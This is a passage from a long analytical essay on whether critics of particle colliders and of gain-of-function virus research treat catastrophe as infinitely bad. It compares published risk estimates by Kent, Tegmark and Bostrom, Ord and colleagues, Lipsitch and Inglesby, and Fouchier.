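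The weak point in the argument from the Moon's survival is that cosmic rays produce faster debris than colliders do. In a collider, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, so whatever they make can end up almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon, the debris flies onward at nearly the speed of light. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out that a fast strangelet would almost certainly break apart when it hit other nuclei, but a slow one might survive, come to rest and start growing. The Moon might therefore have survived only because any strangelets produced there were fast.

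Dar and colleagues looked for natural collisions that resemble those in a collider. Two cosmic rays occasionally meet head-on in space, and any slow strangelets they made would drift in the gas from which new stars form. A strangelet inside a star would eventually convert it to strange matter, in an explosion much like a supernova. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae every thousand years, so strangelets cannot be destroying stars more often than that. Dar and colleagues used this limit to calculate that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth was below 1 in 500 million for each year of running, or 1 in 50 million over its planned ten years.

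Even this argument has a gap, as Jaffe and colleagues noted. A strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decay before any star could absorb it. At RHIC, it might still last long enough to start a catastrophe. Jaffe and colleagues did not think this likely, but they argued that no limit is possible if "one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions", and they rested their case mainly on theory.

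### Counting expected deaths

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, thought that the physicists had misjudged how reassuring their limits on the risk were. A 1 in 50 million chance of death is trivial for one person, and Kent compared it to an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. But a disaster at RHIC would kill everyone, so he multiplied the chance by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. Other limits, based on more cautious or less cautious assumptions about strangelets, give very different totals.

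| Limit, over ten years of running | Chance of disaster, at most | Expected deaths, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction of the Earth | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, main limit | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |

A 1 in 50 million chance of killing all 6.7 billion people alive in 2008 amounts to about 130 expected deaths. At the $2 million per life that Richard Posner used for asteroids, the expected loss would be $260 million, a finite sum that a government could weigh against the value of the physics.

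Kent objected that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He guessed that most people would tolerate ten deaths at most. If we are at all averse to risk, he argued, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 for certain. Alvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the 1 in 50 million limit, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the number of deaths.

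The calculation is not absurd, but its result is easy to misread. The figures in the table are upper limits, and the true chance may be far lower. Kent wrote that if current theory is correct, the risk is "precisely zero". People often attribute the figure of 1 in 50 million to the astronomer Martin Rees and quote it as the odds of disaster, but it is only the limit below which the evidence from supernovae could not exclude a risk. Kent advised asking whether we would go ahead if the limit were the true value. If not, the limit alone is not a good enough reason to proceed, though it might be when combined with theoretical arguments.

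The first version of the Brookhaven paper said that a limit of roughly 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". A risk that high would mean an expected toll of up to 600,000 deaths. After Kent complained, the physicists removed the phrase and said that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Dar and colleagues had made a similar mistake when they wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the yearly chance of disaster were as high as their limit allowed, the collider would more likely than not destroy the Earth in that time.

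Kent also proposed a standard based on British rules for nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Applying the same caution to everyone's death would require the yearly chance of destroying the Earth to be well below 1 in 10¹⁵. The main limit on the risk from RHIC was about two million times too weak to meet this standard. The standard is very demanding, but better evidence could satisfy it, and Kent could not have set such a threshold if he had treated the loss as infinite.

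When Kent included future generations, he arrived at a limit of 1 in 10²² a year. He assumed that 10 billion people at a time would live on Earth for another billion years. Kent called counting future generations controversial, but his objection to the 1 in 50 million limit doesn't depend on it.

Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, considered accepting any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, a looser standard that Kent calls the asteroid test. Kent put that natural risk at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. He replied that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. A collider that passed the test in 1999 could also fail it today without having changed, because asteroid searches have since cut the estimated chance of an impact by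 a 10-kilometre asteroid to about 1 in 15 billion a year.

One of Kent's examples shows how unreliable a precise-looking probability can be. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists at Los Alamos checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. But the Los Alamos analysis contained no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on it, suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

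### Why survival is weak evidence

The simplest version of the cosmic-ray argument is that cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years and we are still here. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, explained why this is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that cosmic rays have destroyed 999 of every 1,000 inhabited planets. People on each surviving planet would look back on billions of years without a catastrophe, just as they would if cosmic rays were harmless. Because only survivors can look back, they can infer little about the danger from their planet's survival.

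The solution is to look at things whose destruction would not have killed the observer. Neighbouring planets and very old stars have also survived, and we would probably be here to notice if they hadn't. This doesn't work for a change in empty space that spreads at the speed of light, because nobody could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such catastrophes were frequent, most regions of space would be wiped out early, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. They concluded that such natural catastrophes strike a given place less often than about once in a billion years.

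The Brookhaven report had suggested that natural collisions were at least 1,000 times more likely than accelerators to trigger a disaster. Dividing the limit for natural collisions, one in a billion a year, by 1,000 gives a limit of one in a trillion a year for accelerators, or at most 0.006 expected deaths a year among 6 billion people. Tegmark and Bostrom called this "reassuringly small".

Kent's short reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, argued that the date of the Earth's formation is no evidence about the risk of most disasters. A strangelet or an asteroid can destroy a planet only once the planet exists, so forming late takes no more luck than forming early. The objection seems weaker for the change in empty space, which would wipe out a region whether or not its planets had formed yet, and Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the date for that case. Kent also questioned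 the factor of 1,000. On the Brookhaven report's more cautious assumptions it was only 10, which would raise the limit to 1 in 10 billion a year. He also doubted that even one in a trillion was clearly acceptable, given how strict the rules for radiation are.

### The Large Hadron Collider

The second alarm was about CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border. This time the main worry was black holes. Wilczek's reasons for ruling them out no longer held, because theorists had since suggested that space might have extra dimensions too small to notice. If so, gravity could be strong enough at very short distances for colliding particles to form a microscopic black hole.

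In Hawaii, the plaintiffs in Sancho v. Department of Energy asked for an order to stop the collider, but the judge dismissed the case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction. The German chemist Otto Rössler also sued CERN, which has legal immunity in its host countries. The legal scholar Eric Johnson (2009) wrote in *The Black Hole Case* that jurisdictional hurdles had kept every suit from being decided on its merits. Johnson thought a judge who did hear the case would have struggled to find impartial help, because every expert witness would either have a career to protect or be afraid of being swallowed by a black hole.

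CERN had meanwhile asked five physicists to update an earlier safety report. Their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) quantified the cosmic-ray argument. A cosmic ray needs at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts of energy to match an LHC collision. About 250,000 rays that energetic hit the Earth every second, or more than 3 × 10²² since the planet formed. The reviewers expected the LHC's two main detectors to see about 10¹⁷ collisions each over the life of the experiments. Cosmic rays had therefore already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth. The figure is about a billion for the Sun, which has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, and about 10³¹ for the visible universe.

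The review contains the remark "And the planet still exists" and the same remark about the Sun. Tegmark and Bostrom's warning applies to both, since nobody would be here to write a safety review if the Earth or the Sun had been destroyed. It does not apply to the evidence from other stars.

### Closing the gap with dead stars

The difference in speed matters for black holes too. Physicists expect a microscopic black hole to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. If one didn't, it would probably carry an electric charge, so matter would slow it down. Black holes made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun billions of years ago, with no visible harm. But a black hole that was both stable and neutral would interact with matter almost only through gravity. One made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might be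 slow enough to stay.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, closed this gap by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars. These are so dense that they would stop even a fast, neutral black hole. It would then grow much faster than it would inside the Earth, because it would have far more matter within reach. If such black holes existed, cosmic rays would have produced them in these stars long ago and the stars would be gone, but astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

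The argument has to cover every version of the extra-dimensions theory. The versions differ most importantly in the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary weak form, because the strong gravity that makes a black hole grow acts only up to that distance. If the distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would take longer to do serious damage than the solar system has left. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, white dwarfs would have been destroyed at far younger ages than those we observe. These ranges overlap, so at every distance either the Earth is safe or the white dwarfs we see could not have survived. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars, so errors in their assumptions would tend to overstate the danger. They found "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

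### If the safety argument is wrong

Nobody at CERN published odds for a black-hole disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. If that were the whole risk, the expected number of deaths would be less than a billionth of a billionth. But the chance that a physicist has made a mistake is much greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

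Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) expressed this thought as a formula in *Probing the Improbable*. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The vertical bar means "given that".

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report can give only the chance of disaster if its own argument is right. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the report's figure. For 6.7 billion people, this raises the expected deaths from about 7 to about 6,700.

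One chance in a thousand of a serious flaw is a plausible estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. Physicists make mistakes even when they know that lives are at stake. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent.

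Ord and colleagues asked how small the unknown probabilities would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster, given a flaw, must be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overconfident to assume the chance was that low without a substantive argument.

Jaffe and colleagues had already made the substance of a good reply when they wrote about RHIC, the Brookhaven collider. The assumptions that would defeat the cosmic-ray limits, they wrote, "would not make dangerous strangelet production at RHIC more likely". If an engineer finds a mistake in the calculations for a bridge, the bridge will probably still stand. Similarly, an error in the white-dwarf calculation would remove a reason for confidence without giving a reason to expect black holes. For the LHC to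 produce dangerous black holes, gravity would still have to be strong at its energies and Hawking radiation would have to fail. The black holes would also have to lose their electric charge, even though the process that removes it relies on much the same physics as Hawking radiation.

P(X|not A) could therefore be minute. If it is one in a trillion instead of one in a thousand, the formula's second term shrinks to one in 10¹⁵, and the total returns to the report's one in a billion. The formula shows that nobody should take 10⁻⁴⁰ as the whole risk, but not that the real risk is near one in a million.

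Ord and colleagues accept that several independent safety arguments are much better than one, and they praise Giddings and Mangano for providing them. But the arguments may not be fully independent. Lord Kelvin badly underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody in his day knew about radioactivity, and some equally unsuspected physics might undermine several safety arguments at once. The physicists' reply seems stronger when one looks at the particular chain of events that a disaster needs. However, no one knows how to measure P(X|not A), so both the alarming answer and the comforting one depend on a guess at its value.

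### Tomato sauce and infinite costs

Leben, the philosopher whose article on AI was cited earlier, explicitly makes the comparison with Pascal. He opens with Rössler's lawsuit, calls the objection "almost laughable", and asks how probable the end of humanity must be to outweigh the benefits of an experiment. He answers with Pascal's reasoning but applies it only to dangers above some threshold of plausibility, which he doesn't quantify. He suggests that the danger feared from the LHC may fall below it.

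In *Talking About LHC Safety*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2008) makes essentially this charge without mentioning Pascal. He recommends explaining cosmic rays and white dwarfs to people who ask about the danger in good faith. He mocks those who hear the explanation and still say the risk isn't worth taking because nobody can be perfectly sure. Carroll asks them to imagine opening a jar of tomato sauce for dinner. The sauce might contain a mutated virus that will wipe out humanity within two weeks. The chance is tiny but not zero, and they could eat the pasta plain, so by their reasoning they should leave the jar shut. He adds that invisible aliens may be waiting to destroy the Earth if we don't switch on the LHC.

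The sauce is an example of the catastrophe argument, extended until it would forbid everything. The aliens are the many-gods objection. Together they fully answer someone who relies only on the lack of perfect certainty, but not Kent, who said how small the risk would have to be, or Ord and colleagues, who discuss the same problem with a dropped pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, they write, but there is no known way it could, and refusing to drop it seems just as likely to be fatal. The two possibilities cancel out. With colliders, however, physicists had described particular ways a disaster might happen, and excluding them took real work.

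Some people did treat the possible loss as infinite. Roger Pielke Jr., who writes on science policy, discussed Brookhaven in a post about research on dangerous pathogens. He called the calculation simple, because "any non-zero probability of apocalypse" made the expected loss from the experiment infinite. He added that the research was not obviously necessary. A reader signing as KR had made the same argument in the comments on Preposterous Universe's *What Should I Say if Someone Asks Me*, multiplying a minute probability by an infinite loss. KR supported the LHC but wanted physicists to understand how the public saw it. Another reader doubted that KR really considered the loss infinite, and a third asked how anyone knew that failing to build the LHC wouldn't destroy the world.

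Pielke's sentence has the structure of Pascal's wager and the same faults. None of the work on cosmic rays could affect its argument. The argument fails as he states it, although he says we can smile at the episode today and probably meant the sentence as a contrast with pathogen research, where he sees possible large-scale benefits.

### Stopping the machine or checking the work

The plaintiffs in Hawaii wanted a court to stop the LHC, while Kent, as well as Ord and colleagues, mainly wanted better reviews. Kent asked for an agreed limit on acceptable risk before anyone built a risky machine, and for experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. He wrote in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that he was testing the safety arguments and did not claim that the risk was too high. He wanted someone to play devil's advocate. Ord and colleagues similarly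 proposed that one team assess the risk while another looked for flaws, and thought that the LHC needed a review by people from several disciplines.

They had grounds for asking, because four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review worked in CERN's own theory division. One of them, Mangano, had also co-written the black-hole analysis that the review relied on. This doesn't make the physics wrong, and specialists are the most likely to understand it. But an outside check can find errors that a close group might share, and RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the problem with arguing from survival.

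The two demands also need different amounts of evidence. Closing a collider permanently means giving up everything that physicists might learn from it. A second review requires paying some salaries and perhaps waiting a few months. A chance of disaster too small to justify closing the machine might easily justify the review, just as people read a contract before signing it even when they expect to find nothing wrong.

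The charge fits anyone who wanted the collider stopped merely because nobody could rule out a disaster. It doesn't necessarily fit the people who sued. A lawsuit can rest on a specific mechanism and a claim about how likely it is, and no court got far enough to test the plaintiffs' claims. The charge doesn't fit Kent, whose conclusion would change if the limits improved. Ord and colleagues also kept the stakes finite, counting 6.5 billion deaths and leaving out future generations. Critics can fairly complain that some of their probabilities were only illustrations, though Ord and colleagues acknowledged this.

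### The next collider

Since the LHC began running, its physicists have looked for the black holes that people feared. According to Actu Alt Plus' *10 millions de milliards de collisions au LHC* (2026), the collisions that one of its main detectors recorded between 2016 and 2018 produced none, which rules them out up to 88 percent of the energy available. The search for short-lived ones continues, as Lea reported in *Large Hadron Collider is still on the hunt* (2026). Failing to find black holes doesn't prove that they can't exist, but it makes the first step in the disaster scenario look less likely than it did in 2008.

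CERN hopes to build a larger machine, the Future Circular Collider. France held a four-month public debate about it. *Projet FCC du CERN* (Boudoul, Vacavant and Sarazin, 2026) describes the debate as a discussion of the project's scientific aims, environmental effects and impact on the region. *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026) presents funding as the unsettled question. Strangelets and black holes no longer seem to be part of the argument. However, the old safety calculations would not automatically cover a machine with much higher collision energies, because cosmic rays become rarer as their energy rises, so fewer equivalent collisions have occurred in nature.

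## Do critics of gain-of-function research treat a pandemic as infinitely bad?

In this debate, gain-of-function research means experiments that scientists expect to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more virulent, though biologists also use the term for much harmless work. Scientists do these risky experiments to learn which natural viruses might start a pandemic. Critics fear that an escaped virus will start one, and some defenders have replied that the critics treat such a pandemic as infinitely bad, which is in substance the charge of Pascal's wager. The charge is easier to test here than it was for colliders, because influenza pandemics happen a few times a century and laboratory workers sometimes infect themselves, so both sides have records to calculate from.

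The dispute began in 2011. Two groups of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had produced versions of the bird flu H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. Natural H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections, but it did not pass from person to person. A US advisory board first wanted the methods left out of the published papers, then approved revised versions in full, and both papers appeared in 2012. Meanwhile, 39 influenza researchers had agreed to stop such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

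In 2014, after US government laboratories mishandled anthrax, smallpox and H5N1, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted principles for deciding which projects to fund (Evans 2018, *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*). In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government adopted a stricter policy.

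### The apocalyptic fallacy

In October 2014 the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale and the philosopher Don Howard published an essay about the rhetoric of the dispute. Technology Liberation Front's *Regarding the Use of Apocalyptic Rhetoric in Policy Debates* (2014) quotes its main passage with approval. The three wrote that apocalyptic scenarios raise "the possibility for infinite suffering" without regard to how likely it is, and called this the apocalyptic fallacy. Someone who commits it describes consequences so dire that, however improbable, they could justify rejecting any new invention. The fallacy, they added, is "meaningless in the absence of objective numbers". They also noted that gene splicing had brought many benefits without the disasters people once feared, and that physicists had switched on the Large Hadron Collider and "we are still here". The gene-splicing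 record is decent evidence, but the collider example is the argument from survival that Tegmark and Bostrom had warned about.

Four years later, the same three made the accusation more exact in *The Silver Lining in Gain-of-Function Experiments with Pathogens of Pandemic Potential* (Imperiale, Howard and Casadevall, 2018). They wrote that imagining an accidental global pandemic as one possible outcome of the research is "tantamount to assigning infinite negative utility" to it. As in Pascal's table, the infinite term would then outweigh any benefit, "excepting eternal salvation for all of humankind". They didn't name Pascal, and the mention of salvation is the closest they came. They finished with a version of the many-gods objection. Any casual act might start the next world war, so caution would require us to do nothing, but doing nothing might also lead to our extinction.

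All of this is correct for infinite losses, but the step that relies on the word "tantamount" is doubtful, because imagining a disaster doesn't make it infinitely bad. A homeowner who imagines a fire can still put the loss at $1 million. Imperiale and colleagues themselves describe the feared outcome as the death of "a significant fraction" of humanity, and a fraction of 7 billion people is a finite number.

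They also dispute the critics' probabilities, suggesting that laboratories have tightened their procedures and that the yearly rate of accidental exposures might now be ten to a hundred times lower than it seemed in 2013. This objection would be pointless if the critics really thought the loss was infinite, because their conclusion would then not depend on the accident rate.

### What the critics calculated

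The critics had begun publishing risk estimates before the 2014 essay objected to the lack of them. In May 2014, Lipsitch and Galvani estimated in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that ten laboratories working for a decade at US standards would have a nearly 20 percent chance of at least one accidental infection.

The best-known estimate followed in December, in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014). US laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens had recorded 4 accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. That is a rate of about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. Models of influenza's spread gave a 5 to 60 percent chance that one infected worker would set off a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01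 to 0.1 percent chance that a laboratory will start a pandemic in any one year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby next estimated how many people a pandemic would kill. Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, and they applied that range to the roughly 7 billion people then alive. They assumed that the virus would kill between 1 percent of the people it infected, if it had become much weaker, and 60 percent, the rate among confirmed human cases of H5N1. They first gave the result as 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but their figures multiply to between 17 million and 1.6 billion. A correction in 2015 changed the range to 20 million to 1.6 billion.

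The corrected figures give an expected toll of between 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year (0.01 percent of 20 million) and 1.6 million (0.1 percent of 1.6 billion). Imperiale and colleagues, who accuse the critics of treating the loss as infinite, report the toll of an accident as 200,000 to 16 million deaths, which is a hundred times too low.

The top of this range is open to fair criticism because it combines the highest chance of spread, the highest infection rate and the highest death rate, and is 800 times the bottom. Lipsitch and Inglesby said that their numbers "should be discussed, challenged, and modified", and listed reasons why they might be too high or too low. Many of the laboratories doing this work are safer than ordinary level 3 laboratories, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety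 levels, which makes the accident rate at level 3 look lower than it is, and some countries have weaker rules than the United States.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, report a lower estimate by Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that assessed the research during the funding pause. Gryphon put the chance that an accident anywhere in the United States would cause a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure is for one laboratory, and about 15 were subject to the pause. At their rate, 15 laboratories would together have a chance of roughly 0.15 to 1.5 percent a year, and even the low end of that range is above Gryphon's highest estimate.

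Gryphon also estimated that an outbreak of ordinary, unmodified influenza from a laboratory could kill 4 million to 80 million people. Its lowest figures give an expected toll of 80 deaths a year for the entire country (0.002 percent of 4 million), and its highest give 80,000. A funding agency could weigh either number against the lives the research might save.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled Gryphon's probabilities to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon considered about as serious a risk as accidents. They then multiplied by four to cover the whole world, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The result is an annual probability of 0.016 to 0.8 percent, half of it from misuse.

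They also assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to human extinction, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". This assumption brings the argument closer to Pascal's mugging, since much of their case for spending money on this risk depends on counting future generations. But extinction adds little to the expected deaths of people now alive. At the low end of the worldwide estimate, ordinary pandemics account for about 640 expected deaths a year and extinction for about 110. As with asteroids, most of the argument for caution would still hold if extinction were impossible.

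The critics' conclusion also depends on how likely a pandemic is. If the probability were a thousand times smaller, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate would fall to 2 deaths per laboratory-year, which the benefits of useful research might easily outweigh. They also say they strongly support research on highly dangerous organisms, because almost all of it can go ahead with "negligible or no risk" of a new pathogen spreading worldwide. If they thought a pandemic infinitely bad, they could not accept even a negligible risk of one.

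Some of the language in the debate suits the charge better. A New York Times editorial had the headline "An Engineered Doomsday". The blog post *October 14, 2014 (bis)* (2014), apparently by the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, mentions the headline but insists that scientists opposed to the research "do not use apocalyptic rhetoric". That is a little generous, since Lipsitch warned in January 2015 of "a global catastrophe" that could kill millions of people, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *dangerous pathogen research should be stopped for good*. But that is still a finite loss, and Lipsitch also complained that the research had "little public health benefit". The size of the benefit would be irrelevant if the loss were infinite. Some of the most alarming language came from Fouchier, who had called his own virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can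 make".

### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier answered the critics in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, in which he calculated that someone in his laboratory would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. His figure is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's by a factor of about 40 million, and the difference comes from eight adjustments.

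| Reason for the lower estimate | Divides the risk by about |
|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus | 4 |
| He counts risk per worker, and his laboratory has only ten | 3.4 |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination makes infection less likely | 3 |
| Staff take antiviral drugs after a known exposure | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated staff shed less virus | 100 |
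| Staff go into quarantine after a known exposure | 100 |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic influenza | 2 |

The first five together reduce the chance of an infection by a factor of about 2,000. The last three reduce the chance of further spread after an infection by a factor of 20,000.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed most of these. They pointed out that a record with no viral infections doesn't show that the rate is very low. If the true rate were 3 in 2,044 laboratory-years, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. The record is compatible with any rate up to roughly 0.15 percent, not far below the 0.2 percent they had used. They also noted that accidental viral infections had occurred in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan.

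They accepted that the extra precautions in Fouchier's laboratory should lower the estimated risk, but called the factor of 10 arbitrary. Fouchier himself had said that the size of the improvement was unknown and that his figure was an assumption. They thought he had partly counted vaccines and drugs twice, because many of the workers in the US records already had that protection. They also estimated from clinical data that vaccination and treatment make an infected person 5 to 8 times less infectious, far below the factor of 100.

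Their most damaging objection is that drugs and quarantine help only if somebody notices the exposure. In many laboratory infections, nobody identified the cause. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, dangerous material left a high-containment laboratory because staff wrongly believed it was harmless, so the people who received it had no reason to take precautions.

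If one infection in ten went unnoticed and the infected worker went home as usual, those cases alone would keep the chance of further spread at about a tenth of the original 5 to 60 percent, or 0.5 to 6 percent. Fouchier's figure is about 2,000 times lower. Allowing for vaccination and a less contagious virus would narrow the gap but not close it. As with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ for colliders, the chance that the safety argument is wrong is much greater than the calculated risk.

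The two sides also disagreed about how deadly the virus would be. Fouchier thought a death rate of 60 percent was unrealistic, because people with mild cases of H5N1 rarely see a doctor and so don't appear in the statistics. He added that no ferret had died after catching the altered virus through the air. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that there had been only six such ferrets. No deaths among six is statistically compatible with a death rate as high as 46 percent.

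Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, tried accepting part of Fouchier's estimate to see what would follow. Klotz had earlier worked with Edward Sylvester on the same US records and arrived at the same 0.2 percent rate of infection per laboratory-year. This time he used Fouchier's rate, which comes to one in a million. If P is the chance of an infection in one laboratory in one year, the chance of at least one among n laboratories over y years is

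E = 1 − (1 − P)^(yn)

For 30 laboratories over ten years, the chance of an infection, E, is 0.03 percent. Klotz assumed a 10 percent chance that an infection would lead to a pandemic, and 140 million deaths if it did. The expected toll is then 0.0003 × 0.1 × 140 million, or 4,200 deaths. With the 0.2 percent rate, the same calculation gives about 6 million deaths.

Klotz concluded that the research was too dangerous even if every laboratory was as safe as Fouchier said his was. But he had accepted only the first five of Fouchier's adjustments. If he had also accepted Fouchier's figures for further spread, the expected toll would have been at most 1.3 deaths in ten years across all 30 laboratories, which almost any useful research could justify. Whether the experiments are acceptable therefore depends heavily on practical matters, such as how often infections go unnoticed and how well quarantine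 works. The charge of infinite stakes has no bearing on these questions, and critics who treated a pandemic as infinitely bad would have had no reason to argue about them.

### Are the probabilities only guesses?

In *Apocalyptomania*, Howard repeats the point about infinite losses, this time against fears of AI. His deeper objection, made in a separate post on what he calls the moral and intellectual bankruptcy of risk analysis, is that the numbers in a cost-benefit calculation are worthless. He argues that there is no objective scale for suffering, and that nobody can list all the possible outcomes of an action, just as nobody in 1905 could have foreseen nuclear weapons in Einstein's equation. For very rare events such as a global pandemic, he says, there are also no data to base a probability on, which leaves "nothing but blind guessing". In his view, an analyst can therefore produce any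 answer by adjusting the inputs, and the formulas make the result look more scientific than it is.

This is partly right. Nobody has observed the death rate of a virus that doesn't yet exist, and a range of 1 to 60 percent is little better than not knowing. Estimates of the chance that one infection leads to a pandemic come from models, and Imperiale and colleagues say that only one reasonably sophisticated simulation was available.

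A pandemic that starts in a laboratory is the last step in a chain of events, and several of the earlier steps are not rare. Laboratories have recorded accidental infections. Influenza has caused several pandemics in the last hundred years or so, and these show what share of the population a pandemic infects. *October 14, 2014 (bis)* points out that insurers have already calculated the risk of pandemic influenza and suggests that virologists consult them. The whole chain may even have happened before. Lipsitch and Galvani say that an H1N1 influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 came from a laboratory, although Fouchier says that nobody knows what happened.

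Howard's objection also applies to estimates that the risk is low. If probabilities of this kind are blind guesses, then so are Fouchier's estimate of once in 33 billion years and Howard's own remark, in the same post, that the chances of such a pandemic "are low". The objection fits poorly with the 2014 essay he co-wrote, which faulted the critics for having no objective numbers. The post implies that such numbers are impossible, so no critic could meet the essay's demand.

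### The pandemic that the research might prevent

The defenders have a much better argument that doesn't involve infinity. Imperiale and colleagues point out that stopping the research is also risky, because the research might have helped prevent or soften a natural pandemic. They say this risk should "loom just as large" as the risk of an accident, since the pandemic would be just as severe. If the losses are finite, the probabilities matter too, but they may favour the defenders.

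Natural influenza pandemics occur about once every 30 years, according to Fouchier, or with a chance of about 3.3 percent a year. If a natural pandemic and a laboratory one would be equally deadly, then on Gryphon's figures American research would make up for its accidents by reducing the harm from natural pandemics by between 0.06 and 3 percent. The lower figure doesn't seem hard to reach. With Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate and 15 laboratories, the required reduction rises to between 4.5 and 45 percent, which is a lot for one small branch of virology to achieve.

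This calculation compares the research with doing nothing, but Lipsitch and Galvani argue that the real alternative is other research. They borrow a rule from the Nuremberg Code, the 1947 ethics statement on human experiments, that a dangerous experiment should offer benefits no other method can provide. (Imperiale and colleagues object to the reference because of its association with Nazi war crimes, though they accept that people can discuss the principles without the name.) If safer work would do as much to prevent a natural pandemic, giving up the dangerous experiments would not reduce protection, and the opposite risk that the defenders describe would disappear.

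The safer methods on Lipsitch and Galvani's list include computer models of viral proteins, laboratory studies of single proteins, comparisons of gene sequences from natural viruses, and work on vaccines that would protect against many strains of influenza. Most of these are also cheaper, so scientists could examine many more variants for the same money.

Lipsitch and Galvani also doubted that the dangerous experiments offered much protection. Defenders said knowing which mutations to look for would help health officials spot a threatening virus in birds. But between 2008 and 2013 countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of highly pathogenic bird flu, involving over 5 million birds, and the main US database received only about 1,400 complete or partial H5N1 sequences from birds. Most were more than eight months old when they became public. The effect of a mutation also depends on the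 rest of the virus's genes, so one that is dangerous in one strain may have no effect in another. The virus that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked a mutation that experts treat as a warning sign.

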